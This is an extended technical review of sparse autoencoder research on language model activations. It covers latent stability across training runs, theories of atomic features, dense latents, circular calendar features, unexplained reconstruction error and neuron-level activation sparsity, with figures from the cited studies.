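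The result for GPT-2 also depends on how one measures importance. Delisle and Tan measured a latent's importance by replacing its value, wherever it was active, with another of its typical non-zero values. By that measure, 83% of GPT-2's top 50 latents recurred even with PC1 left in, but only 27.5% of Pythia-1.4B's did.

PC1 does not explain the disagreement in the rest of the dictionary. Across all latents, agreement was between 44% and 68% in every model, with or without PC1. Limited data may be part of the reason, since these SAEs were trained on only 5 million activations.

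### When a penalty raises agreement

Delisle and Tan's experiments on Pythia-1.4B suggest that an L1 penalty may make runs agree without making SAEs better at finding real features. Delisle and Tan trained pairs of TopK SAEs with an added L1 penalty of varying strength.

| Strength of L1 penalty | Latents shared between the two runs | Average L0 | Unexplained variance outside PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
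| 0 | 62.5% | 64 | 23% |
| 0.3 | 71.8% | 63 | 23% |
| 1 | 79.4% | 62 | 23% |
| 3 | 87.6% | 50 | 27% |
| 10 | 92.8% | 8 | 54% |

Agreement was highest for the SAEs that missed more than half of the remaining variance. A weak penalty raised agreement without reducing accuracy, which suggests that many dictionaries fit the activations about equally well and that the penalty determines which of them training finds. Chanin and colleagues proved that the L1 penalty favors feature absorption, so two SAEs trained with it could learn the same distorted latents.

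*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev et al., 2026) found a similar trade-off in GPT-2. It defined a latent as stable if it recurred in at least 95% of runs. With about 63 active latents, 81% of L1 SAE latents were stable, compared with 52% of TopK SAE latents, but the L1 SAEs explained less of the variance (83% compared with 89%). Lowering TopK's limit on active latents from 80 to 32 also raised the share of stable latents from 50% to 62%. But too low a limit can make latents mix several features, so agreement between runs is not a safe guide to the right L0.

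### What unstable latents have in common

In their main experiment, Gerasimov and colleagues compared 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 latents and trained on a billion tokens. The average latent recurred in about 75% of the other runs. About 10% of latents were unstable, meaning they recurred in at most 5% of runs. More training reduced this share at first, but it levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

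Unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. They tended to respond to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation, while stable latents more often responded to phrases and broader meanings. To allow for the difference in frequency, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones. Removing the unstable latents still harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing the stable ones.

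Delisle and Tan also found a weak tendency, across all latents, for more important latents to recur more often. The part of their result that seems to conflict with this finding mainly concerns the top of the ranking.

Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that different SAE runs often find the same region of activation space but divide it along different directions. They demonstrated this with artificial data in 32 dimensions, built from 80 features with no special arrangement and 20 that all lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run. Latents for the other 20 recurred only about a quarter of the time, because many sets of directions can describe the same plane.

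In GPT-2, the evidence for shared regions is weaker than the phrase "lower-rank subspaces" suggests. By the paper's measure of effective dimension, the unstable latents occupied 59% to 65% of the 768 dimensions and the stable ones about 80%. Two random subspaces that each contain 60% of the dimensions overlap by 60% on average. There are also only about a fifth as many unstable latents as stable ones, which may lower their effective dimension. Gerasimov and colleagues found better evidence by training a classifier to recognise one SAE's unstable latents from their directions. It worked almost as well on the latents of other SAEs.

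They also trained SAEs with the same settings on a GPT-2 with random weights. Most of the stable latents disappeared, although automatic descriptions of the latents could still score highly. So agreement between runs distinguished the trained network from the random one, while description scores might not have. Because the SAE design was the same in both cases, the design alone can't explain the agreement. But recurring latents need not be sparse features that add together, because tight clusters of activations could also produce the same latents in every run.

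### Dictionaries of different sizes

Even if training runs with the same dictionary size agreed perfectly, a larger dictionary might divide the activations differently. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of features "canonical" if it is unique, complete and impossible to break into smaller parts. They compared SAEs trained on GPT-2 Small, ranging in size from 768 to 98,304 latents.

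One experiment tested whether a smaller SAE was complete by inserting latents from a larger one. Latents with no close match in the smaller SAE tended to improve its reconstruction, so it had been missing information. For example, the SAE with 1,536 latents had one for the phrase "make sure", but the most similar latents in the 768-latent SAE had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to it.

Other latents in the larger SAEs resembled several of the smaller SAE's latents. Leask and colleagues explain this with an example of three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, uses two to describe a blue square, while a dictionary with nine, one for each combination, uses only one. Limiting the number of active latents favours the second dictionary, although it has no separate latent for blue.

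To test whether real latents are combinations of this kind, they trained a second SAE on the 49,152 latent directions of a GPT-2 SAE. It represented each direction with about four of its own 2,304 "meta-latents". The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts that included scientists, famous people and Germany. When GPT-4o-mini was given only the descriptions of a latent's parts, it picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

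The same doubts apply to the second SAE as to the first. It would use an average of about four meta-latents per direction for any set of directions, and here it explained only 55% of the variance. The meta-latents did resemble the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size trained directly on GPT-2's activations, which gives the decompositions some support. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a canonical set, but they leave open whether such a set exists.

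### The case for a definite set of features

Small dictionaries would be incomplete, and their latents would sometimes be mixtures, even if a model did have a definite set of features. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, developed this idea into the strongest case so far for real sparse features. They call the features atoms and assume that

f(x) = A z(x)

where f(x) is the list of d numbers with which the model represents a text x. The columns of A are the directions of M atoms, with M larger than d. The entries of z(x) are the atoms' strengths, which cannot be negative, and at most K of them are non-zero for any text.

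They also assume that no small set of directions can nearly cancel out. For some positive constant γ,

‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖ for every v with at most 2K non-zero entries.

This makes the strengths recoverable once the directions are known. If two codes z and z′, each with at most K active atoms, gave the same f(x), then A(z − z′) would be zero. Since z − z′ has at most 2K non-zero entries, z and z′ would have to be equal. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) states a closely related classical condition, that any set of directions in which one is a weighted sum of the others must contain more than 2K directions.

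The directions themselves are unique only if the texts are also varied enough. Every set of K atoms must occur together in some texts, and their strengths must vary freely enough that they don't all fit into a finite number of lower-dimensional spaces.

Now suppose that another dictionary, with m directions and at most k active at a time, meets the condition on cancellation and reproduces every f(x) exactly. The uniqueness theorem then says:

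- if m = M and k = K, it is the same dictionary, apart from the order of its directions;
- k cannot be smaller than K;
- if m is smaller than M, then k must be at least 2K.

So leaving out even one direction at least doubles the number of active directions that some texts require. Peng and colleagues verified their theoretical results with the proof checker Lean.

The theorem does not cover features that are simply on or off, or sets of mutually exclusive labels. The example of colours and shapes has both. Every blue square has the same strengths of "blue" and "square", so all blue squares lie along one direction. This lets the dictionary with nine combinations use one latent where the other uses two. If the two strengths varied independently, a single latent could not represent every blue square. The colours also exclude one another, which breaks the theorem's assumption that every combination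 of atoms occurs.

#### The recovery principle

Real SAEs probably have fewer latents than there are atoms, and they reconstruct activations only approximately. The recovery principle covers this case. Let pᵢ be the share of texts in which atom i is active, and number the atoms from the most common to the rarest. A dictionary with m latents recovers atom i if

pᵢ ≥ C × (pₘ₊₁ + pₘ₊₂ + … + p_M)

where C is a constant that depends on neither m nor M. In words, an atom must be common enough compared with the combined frequency of all the atoms beyond the m most common. The proof assumes that exactly K atoms are active in every text, that the dictionary also has a limit of K, and that its error is within a constant factor of the lowest possible. Any two atoms must also sometimes occur apart.

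The guarantee is weak. If the frequency of the i-th most common atom is proportional to 1/i², the number of atoms the guarantee covers grows with the square root of the dictionary size m, so making the dictionary 256 times larger multiplies that number by only about 16. In simulations, Peng and colleagues recovered a much larger share of the atoms than the guarantee covers.

#### Three tests

If larger dictionaries keep the common atoms and add rarer ones, many latents in a small SAE should reappear in every larger one. Peng and colleagues tested this on two text-embedding models, Google's Gemini model and the Llama-based Nemotron model, which turn a whole text into a single list of numbers. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on the embeddings of 90 million texts. In the SAEs with 4,096 latents, 72.6% of the directions for Gemini and 69.4% for Nemotron had a match with a cosine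 of at least 0.7 in all five larger SAEs. Matching latents by when they were active, instead of by direction, gave 59.7% and 66.4%.

The theory also predicts that SAEs trained on different texts share the atoms common to both. Across pairs drawn from five data sets, such as one built from Wikipedia and one without it, SAEs shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. For PCA, the overlap was at most 15% and usually about 1%.

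The third test looked at general features and their special cases, such as "starts with a" and "starts with ab". A second version of the recovery principle predicts that a large enough SAE has latents for both. On average, SAEs with 65,536 or 131,072 latents best detected word beginnings, places and biological species at every level of generality. For words starting with "a", the general latent worked well in small SAEs, got worse in medium ones and improved again in the largest. The dip disappeared when the smaller SAEs could use as many active latents as the largest, which suggests that a tight limit on the number of active latents (L0) had caused it.

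These results count against part of Leask and colleagues' case, because general latents persisted or reappeared as dictionaries grew. They also fit poorly with a theory of clusters. When Peng and colleagues divided the same embeddings into more clusters, the clusters became steadily smaller, whereas larger SAEs kept about as many broad latents as before. But the results do not refute Paulo and Belrose's finding that SAEs with different seeds overlap less as dictionaries grow.

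PCA is a weak baseline for the test with different texts. When several components have nearly equal variance, a small change in the data can rotate them freely, so PCA can return different components even on very similar data. Gaussian clouds matched to each set of embeddings would be a better control. If SAEs trained on these clouds agreed about as often as SAEs trained on the embeddings, the agreement would not be evidence of atoms.

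#### Do real models meet the assumptions?

The condition on cancellation rules out opposite directions, because equal amounts of two opposite atoms add to zero. But some of the small networks that Elhage and colleagues trained stored two features as opposite directions in a single dimension. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes pairs of nearly parallel or nearly opposite directions as a known barrier to unique solutions. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, substantial overlap between features is likely unavoidable in large language models.

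Peng and colleagues argue that some of the overlap comes from SAEs that are too small or too tightly limited. The median cosine similarity among latents for two-letter word beginnings that start with "a" was 0.144 in a Gemini SAE with 32,768 latents and 0.008 in one with 131,072. This result supports their argument for only one family of features in one model.

K is unknown for any real model, and it probably varies between texts. Peng and colleagues' simulations suggest that an SAE's limit needs to be close to K but need not match it exactly.

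It is also uncertain how far the results apply to the activations inside a language model, which has to represent each token and predict the next one. Peng and colleagues name such activations as the natural next test. The existing seed experiments on them are compatible with atoms only if the unmatched latents come from too little data, a badly chosen L0 or a dictionary too large for its rarer latents to settle. Too little data is less likely to be the whole explanation, because Gerasimov and colleagues still found unstable latents after 10 billion tokens.

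## What in a model's activations is dense, and what does a sparsity constraint do to it?

Peng and colleagues' theory of atoms assumes that a few sparse features add up to the whole activation. Trained SAEs only partly fit this assumption, because some of their latents are active on a large share of tokens and their reconstructions always omit part of the activation. Either could be a sign that the network also has dense structure, which a method designed to find sparse features would distort or miss.

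### Latents that are active on many tokens

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, call a latent dense if it is active on more than 10% of tokens. They examined Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, which have about 16,000 latents per layer. Their counts imply that about 105 latents in the last layer, or 0.6% of the dictionary, are dense. The dense share is steady through the middle layers and rises in the last two.

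Dense latents account for much more than 0.6% of the activity. If 105 latents are each active on at least a tenth of tokens, the average token activates at least 10.5 of them. In an SAE with an L0 of 60, that would be more than a sixth of the active latents.

The training objective of a JumpReLU SAE seems to discourage dense latents, because each active latent adds λ to the penalty. If an activation extends a distance s along a latent's direction, and that direction is perpendicular to the others in use, activating the latent reduces the squared error by s². Training therefore favours activating the latent wherever s² is greater than λ, whether that is on one token in a thousand or on half of them. A dense latent adds a lot to the average penalty, so it should remain dense only if activations extend far along its direction on many tokens. Dense latents are therefore better evidence about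 the network than a low L0 is, because the penalty discourages dense latents but directly favours a low L0.

Dense latents could still be an accident of training. To check, Sun and colleagues trained their own TopK SAEs on the last layer, removed the subspace spanned by the dense latents from the activations, and trained a new SAE on what was left. Almost no dense latents appeared. If training made some latents dense regardless of the data, new ones should have appeared in the remaining directions. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents, the new SAE still had many dense ones. The results were the same for two dictionary sizes.

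Most of the densest latents come in pairs with opposite directions. A latent's value cannot be negative, so an SAE needs two latents to represent a quantity that can take either sign. If activations follow a bell curve along some direction, and each latent of a pair is active when the value is more than half a standard deviation from the mean on its side, then each is active on 31% of tokens. A Gaussian cloud with a few directions of very high variance could therefore produce the same pairs, and removing those directions would also make the pairs disappear. The retraining test shows that the activations are dense along these directions, but not that the network uses them.

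Sun and colleagues looked for the roles of dense latents layer by layer.

| Role | Layers | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Position in the text | Sentence and paragraph mostly before layer 10, whole text throughout | Values track the distance from the last full stop, the last line break or the start |
| Kind of word | Early | Active mainly on nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs |
| Current topic | Middle | The active latent of a pair often switches when the topic changes |
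| Confidence | Last | Removing some latents changes how spread out the model's predictions are |
| First letter of the next token | Last | The latent raises or lowers the scores of tokens that start with one letter |

One further pair usually reconstructs most of the dominant first principal component. Dense coding makes sense for position, which is relevant to every prediction.

The best evidence that models use dense latents comes from their effect on confidence. Some dense latents point along directions that have almost no direct effect on the scores of possible next tokens. Removing one pair of these latents made the model's predictions more confident, and freezing the step that rescales each activation by its length substantially reduced this effect. The pair probably makes activations longer, so that rescaling shrinks the differences between the scores.

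The topic latents also affect behaviour. Steering the model towards one latent of a pair often moved its text towards whatever that latent had tracked earlier in the same passage. A language model judge compared the text with examples. For the best pairs, it rated 2 to 5% of cases unclear when the examples came from the same passage, and 53 to 80% when they came from other passages. These latents may therefore have no fixed meaning, which is a problem for anyone who labels latents from unrelated examples.

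Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense latents. They suspect some are noisy blends of sparse features. Others may span the right subspace but point in the wrong directions within it, because latents that are nearly always active together can be mixed without making the code less sparse.

### One stable direction and a hundred variable ones

An SAE can represent dense structure with a few dense latents if the structure occupies only a few directions. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, examine what happens when it occupies many. They write an activation from a passage of step-by-step reasoning as

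h = a v₁ + b g

where v₁ is a direction that many such passages share, for instance one for the word "wait". The vector g stands for everything that varies between passages, such as phrasing and the order of steps. It follows a bell curve, spread evenly over many directions perpendicular to v₁, and its average squared length is 1.

Let a and b both be 1, so the two parts are equally large. Let the dictionary contain exactly the right directions, with weights that can be positive or negative. Without a sparsity constraint, the reconstruction is perfect.

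An L1 penalty with λ = 0.4 shrinks every weight by 0.2 and sets anything smaller to zero. The weight on v₁ falls from 1 to 0.8. If g has 100 directions, its typical size along each is 0.1, so a weight stays nonzero only if it starts more than two standard deviations from zero. About five of the 100 do, and they lose most of their size. The table shows how much of each part's squared length remains under this penalty and under a TopK code with five active latents.

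| Part of the activation | L1 penalty | TopK, five active |
|---|---|---|
| Stable direction | 64% | 100% |
| Variation over 4 directions | 50% | 100% |
| Variation over 100 directions | 1.2% | About 23% |
| Variation over 1,000 directions | Practically 0 | About 4% |

An analyst who looked only at the active latents would find a clear "wait" latent and little else, although half of the activation was something different.

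The loss occurs because the variation is dense. If each passage extended a distance of 1 along just one of the 100 directions, the variation would be equally large, but the sparse code would keep as much of it as it keeps of the stable direction. This shows what a sparse code does to dense variation, but it doesn't show that reasoning in a language model is dense.

Ma and colleagues then tested latents that earlier methods would have labelled as reasoning features. In six models, they selected the 100 latents whose peak activity differed most between reasoning text and ordinary web text. When they inserted a few of each latent's most activating tokens into the web text, 45 to 90% of the latents became significantly more active, depending on the model, layer and data. These figures include small effects, and in the main experiments the effect was large for 23 to 66% of the latents.

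They examined 248 of the latents that had not reacted to inserted tokens. For each, Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote non-reasoning text meant to activate the latent and paraphrases of reasoning meant to barely activate it. It found counterexamples for all 248, so none met the paper's definition of a genuine reasoning feature.

These results fit the argument about sparsity but don't test it. The selection method picks out anything that differs between two kinds of text, including cue words, so it might have found cue detectors even without a sparsity constraint. A dense probe trained on the same texts and tested on the same counterexamples would show how much sparsity contributes. The search for counterexamples is also so demanding that even a good detector of reasoning might fail it. Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single latents and leave open the possibility that reasoning is spread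 over many of them.

### Features that need more than one direction

Some features may take several numbers to represent. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, count a feature as truly multidimensional only if no rotation or shift of its coordinates splits it into independent parts, or into parts that never occur together. For example, latitude and longitude could be independent parts, and dog breeds could be parts that never occur together. A circle can't be split in either way, because its two coordinates constrain each other and are both non-zero at most points.

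Engels and colleagues found such features by grouping SAE latents with similar directions and examining the shape each group reconstructed. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week and the months of the year lay on circles in calendar order. Interventions indicated that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles for calendar arithmetic, such as working out which day is two days after Monday.

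A sparsity penalty tends to split a circle into what look like separate features. Two pairs of opposite latents can describe a circle of radius 1 exactly, with two latents active at most points, so a penalty of λ per active latent comes to 2λ. Seven evenly spaced latents, with one active at a time, leave an average squared error of about 0.06, for a total of λ + 0.06. When λ exceeds 0.06, this total is lower than 2λ, so training with the penalty favours the seven latents over an exact description with two numbers.

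For weekdays, though, seven latents may be the better description. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested whether the points between two days are meaningful in Llama-3.1-8B. At an early layer, they moved the activation for a weekday around the circle in equal steps and measured the effect on later layers and on the output. The effect was small near each day and large in between. The regions of low sensitivity also extended inwards and outwards from the circle, like seven spokes.

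Activations from natural text clustered around the spokes and left the gaps between them empty. Time of day did not fill the gaps either, since hours shifted the activation by at most 6.3° around the circle, compared with 44° to 60° between neighbouring days. Unrelated phrases such as "very rainy" shifted it about as much as hours did. Moving the activation around the circle hardly changed the hour the model predicted, but moving it along a direction off the circle changed it by one to two hours.

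Under a strict reading of the definition of a multidimensional feature, the seven spokes split into simpler parts, because each lies on its own line and no two occur together. The best-known example of a feature that needs two dimensions may therefore be seven one-dimensional features arranged in a plane. But other researchers found that the output changed smoothly as they moved the activation from one day to another in later layers, and Gupta and colleagues also found a smoother response there.

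Quantities such as years and temperatures are more plausibly continuous. Bhalla and colleagues trained SAEs of five designs on a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B and found that reconstructing each quantity took many more latents than the number of dimensions it occupied. Some of the latents for years were active only for years with a particular last digit, while others carried information about the decade. The SAEs neither covered each quantity's curve with a compact group of latents nor divided it cleanly into segments.

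In artificial data built from 48 known shapes, latents formed compact groups when the limit was about four active latents. Tighter limits scattered a shape across unrelated latents, and looser limits added redundant ones.

However, both papers model an activation as a sparse sum, using a few of many multidimensional features. Only the coordinates within each feature are dense.

### Features that occur together

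The argument that superposition needs sparse features assumes that the features are roughly independent. If two features always occur together, a single number is enough to recover both, however often they are present.

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, studied cases between these extremes. They trained a small network to compress lists of which of 10,000 common words occur in a stretch of Wikipedia text. It rebuilds the entry for word i as

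f̂ᵢ = max(0, ‖wᵢ‖² fᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢ·wⱼ) fⱼ + bᵢ)

where fⱼ is 1 if word j occurs and 0 if not, wⱼ is the word's direction, and bᵢ is an offset. The sum over the other words is the interference. It is noise if the words are unrelated. But if "December" and "Christmas" have similar directions, the presence of "December" helps to rebuild "Christmas".

The network used this when it had only 200 dimensions for the 10,000 words, and related words formed clusters. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions but came back when training penalised large weights, as language model training usually does. In a network with 1,000 dimensions, the months lay on a circle.

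Applying PCA directly to the twelve columns of word occurrences also arranges the months in a circle, because neighbouring months tend to appear in the same passages. A circle in a language model's activations could come from the same co-occurrence pattern, even if the model never computes with it.

These results weaken the argument that superposition implies sparsity, because a network can store more features than it has dimensions without the features being very rare, if they are correlated enough. The results also add to the doubts about choosing L0 by minimising the overlap between latents. But Prieto and colleagues studied a network that only compresses word lists, and the results may not hold for language models, which also have to compute with what they store.

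### What the reconstruction leaves out

Neuroscientists compared undetected nerve cells to dark matter, and SAE researchers use the same term for the part of an activation that an SAE fails to reconstruct. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, divide it into three parts:

error = dense structure + features without a latent + error introduced by the SAE

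A linear map from the activation explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vector, depending on the SAE. A linear map explained more of the variance in the error's squared length, between 70% and 95%.

A linear map can recover missing features and dense structure that have their own directions, because the error along those directions is the activation's component there. It cannot so easily predict which latents the SAE will wrongly activate or leave out, since that depends on thresholds. The linear part of the error should therefore consist mostly of missing features and dense structure, and the nonlinear part mostly of the SAE's mistakes in selecting latents.

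In the middle layers of two Gemma 2 models, the linear part of the error shrank as dictionaries grew, but the nonlinear part stayed roughly constant at a given L0. In other layers, the nonlinear part seemed to shrink somewhat. Choosing the active latents with a slower, more accurate method reduced the total error by 3 to 5% and left the nonlinear part almost unchanged.

In Engels and colleagues' model, dense structure that no SAE can learn would show up mainly as linear error that remains however large the dictionary, rather than as the constant part. The curve they fitted to SAEs of one Gemma layer levels off above the nonlinear part, so some linear error could remain. But estimating its size requires extending the curve far beyond the SAEs that exist. *The Geometric Wall* (2026), which relates SAE scaling to the curved structure of activations, reports that reconstruction error varies substantially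 between layers, so a curve from one layer may not hold for another.

Engels and colleagues tested their method on artificial activations made from an SAE's output. Their estimates of dense noise and introduced error correlated with the amounts they had added at 0.98 and 0.90, respectively. The method failed on sums of 100,000 random directions in 4,000 dimensions, where a nonlinear part appeared even without dense noise or introduced error. Rare features that overlap heavily could therefore also contribute to the part that stays constant in Gemma.

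### Dense structure or rare features?

The remainder probably contains both rare features and dense structure, in unknown proportions, along with errors that the SAE introduces. The evidence for rare features is more direct. Larger dictionaries reduce the linear error, and Leask and colleagues found that latents from larger SAEs contain information that smaller ones lack.

Rare features would also produce slow improvement. Suppose a model has a billion features of equal strength with perpendicular directions, each feature's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, and an SAE learns the most common ones. Increasing the number of latents 64-fold, from 16,384 to 1,048,576, would then reduce the error from missing features by only 38%. Over the range of SAE sizes that researchers can train, an error curve that falls this slowly is hard to distinguish from one that levels off.

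Other findings fit this reading less well. Large SAEs mostly fail on the same tokens as small ones. Engels and colleagues also trained a new SAE on each part of the error. The SAE for the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its latents were about 5 percentage points less interpretable. These gaps are small for two parts that supposedly differ in kind.

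The confidence latents show that Gemma uses some dense structure, but an SAE already has latents for that structure, so it isn't part of the remainder. SAEs would lose dense structure that extends over hundreds of directions, like the variation in Ma and colleagues' argument, but nobody has yet demonstrated such structure in a language model. Restoring either part of the error improves the model's predictions roughly in proportion to that part's size. We would expect this under both readings, so the remainder's effect on predictions doesn't show which is correct.

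Locally dense models haven't recovered the remainder either. Shafran and colleagues found that their mixtures, with ten dense directions per region, had higher reconstruction error than SAEs in every setting they tested, possibly because ten directions are too few.

A more direct test would be to train SAEs with a small block of directions that are always available and carry no penalty, an idea close to the "low-rank dense side channels" that Engels and colleagues suggest. If much of the remainder is dense and lies in a limited number of directions, even a small block should reduce the error sharply. If the remainder consists of rare features, the block should help little, and the error should keep falling as the sparse dictionary grows. Neither the block nor a larger dictionary would help with dense structure spread over most of the activation space, which would be hard to distinguish from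 the SAE's own mistakes.

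## Are a model's own neurons sparse before any decomposition?

Researchers can measure a model's own neurons without a learned dictionary, which avoids errors introduced by a sparse autoencoder (SAE). But a rotation can turn a sparse code into a dense one, so the measurement is informative only where the neuron axes have some special role. They have one in only some parts of a transformer.

### Where the axes matter

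A transformer keeps a running list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Attention layers move information between tokens, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) process each token separately. Both read from the stream and add their results to it. In its simplest form, an MLP computes

MLP(x) = Σ σ(kᵢ·x) vᵢ

where x is what the MLP reads from the stream, kᵢ is the direction that neuron i responds to, vᵢ is the direction it writes, and σ is a nonlinear function. One common choice for σ is ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. The values σ(kᵢ·x) are the MLP activations, and the whole sum is the MLP output.

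The function σ acts on each neuron separately, so its effect depends on the choice of axes. Suppose two neurons receive 1 and −1. ReLU turns the pair into (1, 0). If we first rotate the pair by 45°, it becomes (1.41, 0), which ReLU doesn't change, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). The neuron axes are therefore called a privileged basis. The residual stream has no such basis, because the layers read and write it through weight matrices that could be adjusted to cancel any rotation. Training may still make some of its axes special, as the massive values in a few entries suggest.

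A privileged basis encourages features to align with neurons but doesn't force them to. *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* describes an SAE trained on the activations of the 2,048 MLP neurons in a one-layer model. About 4% of the latents had directions that lay mostly along one neuron, another 4% involved up to ten or so, and 92% were spread over many. Yet for almost all latents, the kurtosis of the direction's entries was higher than it would be after a random rotation, so the neuron axes mattered even for latents spread over many neurons. The post doesn't rule out that some of this spread came from noise in the SAE.

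### Activity in ReLU networks

ReLU produces exact zeros, so counting active neurons is easy. Li, You and colleagues (2022), in *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, counted them in T5-Base, a language model with 3,072 neurons in each MLP. Before training, about half were active on a typical token. After training, the average over all layers was 2.7%, or about 83 neurons, and the densest layer had 12% active.

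In the first layer, 93.5% of the neurons were active on fewer than a tenth of the tokens, and none was permanently silent. A few neurons were active about half the time, but these results rule out the extreme form of pseudosparseness, in which the same few neurons account for all the activity.

Li and colleagues found that neurons can become sparse even without training data that has sparse structure. They trained image models on random labels, and then on images of random pixels. In both cases, fewer than 10% of the neurons in each layer were active. With an endless supply of new random images and labels, some middle layers reached 10 to 20%, still far below the 50% at the start of training.

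They suspect that training itself quietens the neurons. Let aᵢ be the value of an active neuron and y the target, and suppose the training error is ½‖Σ aⱼvⱼ − y‖². The slope of the error with respect to aᵢ is

vᵢ · (Σ aⱼvⱼ − y)

At the start of training, the output directions are random, centred on zero and unrelated to y. All the terms then average to zero except aᵢ‖vᵢ‖², which is positive, so lowering aᵢ reduces the error on average. In other words, an active neuron with a random output mostly adds noise. This argument applies only to the beginning of training, because the output directions soon start to depend on the targets.

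The activation rate therefore distinguishes a trained network from an untrained one, which description scores for SAE latents often fail to do, but it doesn't distinguish a network trained on images from one trained only on noise. A low rate also doesn't show that a neuron detects something rare, since a high threshold keeps a neuron mostly inactive even on Gaussian noise.

### Current models rarely produce exact zeros

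Some recent models use the square of ReLU, which is zero for the same inputs. *BitSparse* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that 92.7% of the MLP activations in NVIDIA's Nemotron-H-8B were zero. The share was at least 91.7% in each of 256 batches of text. In a much smaller model, Modded-NanoGPT, the share rose from about 50% to 82% during training.

Most current models use a gated MLP instead. According to *Prox* (2026), the most widely adopted version is SwiGLU, which Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral all have:

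MLP(x) = (xW_up ⊙ SiLU(xW_gate)) W_down

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry, and SiLU(z) = z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). For inputs of −1 and −5, SiLU gives −0.27 and −0.03. Its output is exactly zero only when its input is zero, so if any nonzero value counts as active, nearly every neuron is active on every token.

To get a more useful figure, researchers have to decide which values are small enough to ignore. In *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) based this choice on the model's accuracy. They kept the largest values on each token and looked for the largest share of the values they could set to zero while the model kept at least 99% of its accuracy on a set of standard tasks. They did this separately for the MLP activations, the gate and the MLP's input.

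| Model | MLP activations | Gate | MLP input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52% | 28% | 37% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 50% | 23% | 29% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 74% | 53% | 51% |
| Gemma 3 27B, instruction-tuned | 84% | 68% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 66% | 40% | 54% |

Larger models could generally lose more, and the figure varied a good deal from task to task.

These percentages need a null model too. If the values on a token are Gaussian with mean zero, the smaller half of them holds only 7% of the squared length. A network that tolerates an error of that size could lose half its values even if they had no sparse structure, so Llama's 52% is weak evidence. Gemma's 74% is somewhat better evidence, since the smallest 74% of Gaussian values hold about 26% of the squared length. But a gated MLP multiplies two numbers together, and even without sparse structure, the product of two independent Gaussian values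 has a reduced kurtosis of 6. The last column of the table gives another reason for caution, because Llama could lose more of the MLP's input than of the gate, even though that input comes from the residual stream, which has no privileged basis.

In mixture-of-experts models, the architecture makes many neurons inactive. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 separate MLPs, or experts, in each layer and uses eight of them per token, so about 94% of its MLP neurons are not used for any given token. The designers chose the number of active experts, much as an analyst chooses k for a TopK SAE, but here the model itself runs without the other experts.

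### A circuit of about 200 neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, asked how many neurons a model needs for one task. They studied subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. For example, the model should prefer "are" to "is" after "The parents", and "is" to "are" after "The parent". Three other sentence patterns put more words between subject and verb or added a second noun. For each pattern, they selected neurons using 300 pairs of sentences and tested those neurons on 40 other pairs.

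A circuit, in this setting, is a set of units that can do the task when everything else is held at its average value. Let m be the difference between the model's scores for the right and wrong verb forms. The faithfulness of a circuit is

(m with only the circuit intact − m with nothing intact) / (m of the full model − m with nothing intact)

Completeness uses the same formula but disables the circuit and leaves everything else intact. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0.

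To find circuits, Arora and colleagues gave every unit an attribution score, an estimate of its effect on m, and kept the units with the highest scores. They began with integrated gradients, a standard method. It changes a unit's value in small steps from its value on the altered sentence to its value on the original, averages the slope of m over those steps, and multiplies that average by the total change in the unit's value.

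Circuits made of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than similarly faithful circuits made of MLP outputs. Earlier comparisons had used the outputs to represent "neurons", which made neurons look far worse than SAE latents. Arora and colleagues attribute the difference to the activations' privileged basis. The MLP output is instead written in the coordinates of the residual stream, where a single variable may be spread over many entries. Consistent with this explanation, the attribution scores of MLP activations had more extreme values than those of MLP outputs, so a few neurons accounted for more of the total.

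With integrated gradients, neurons still needed somewhat larger circuits than SAE latents did. A different attribution method, RelP, eliminated this difference. RelP holds the attention pattern, the rescaling of activations and the nonlinear part of SiLU at their values on the current sentence. The rest of the computation is linear except where the gated MLP multiplies two numbers, and there RelP halves the credit given to each. If a product is 3 × 4 = 12, crediting each factor with its value times its slope gives 12 + 12 = 24, while halving gives 6 + 6 = 12, so the credits add up to the result. RelP needs one backward pass, compared with ten for integrated gradients in these experiments, and it avoids the noise that affects integrated gradients in deep models.

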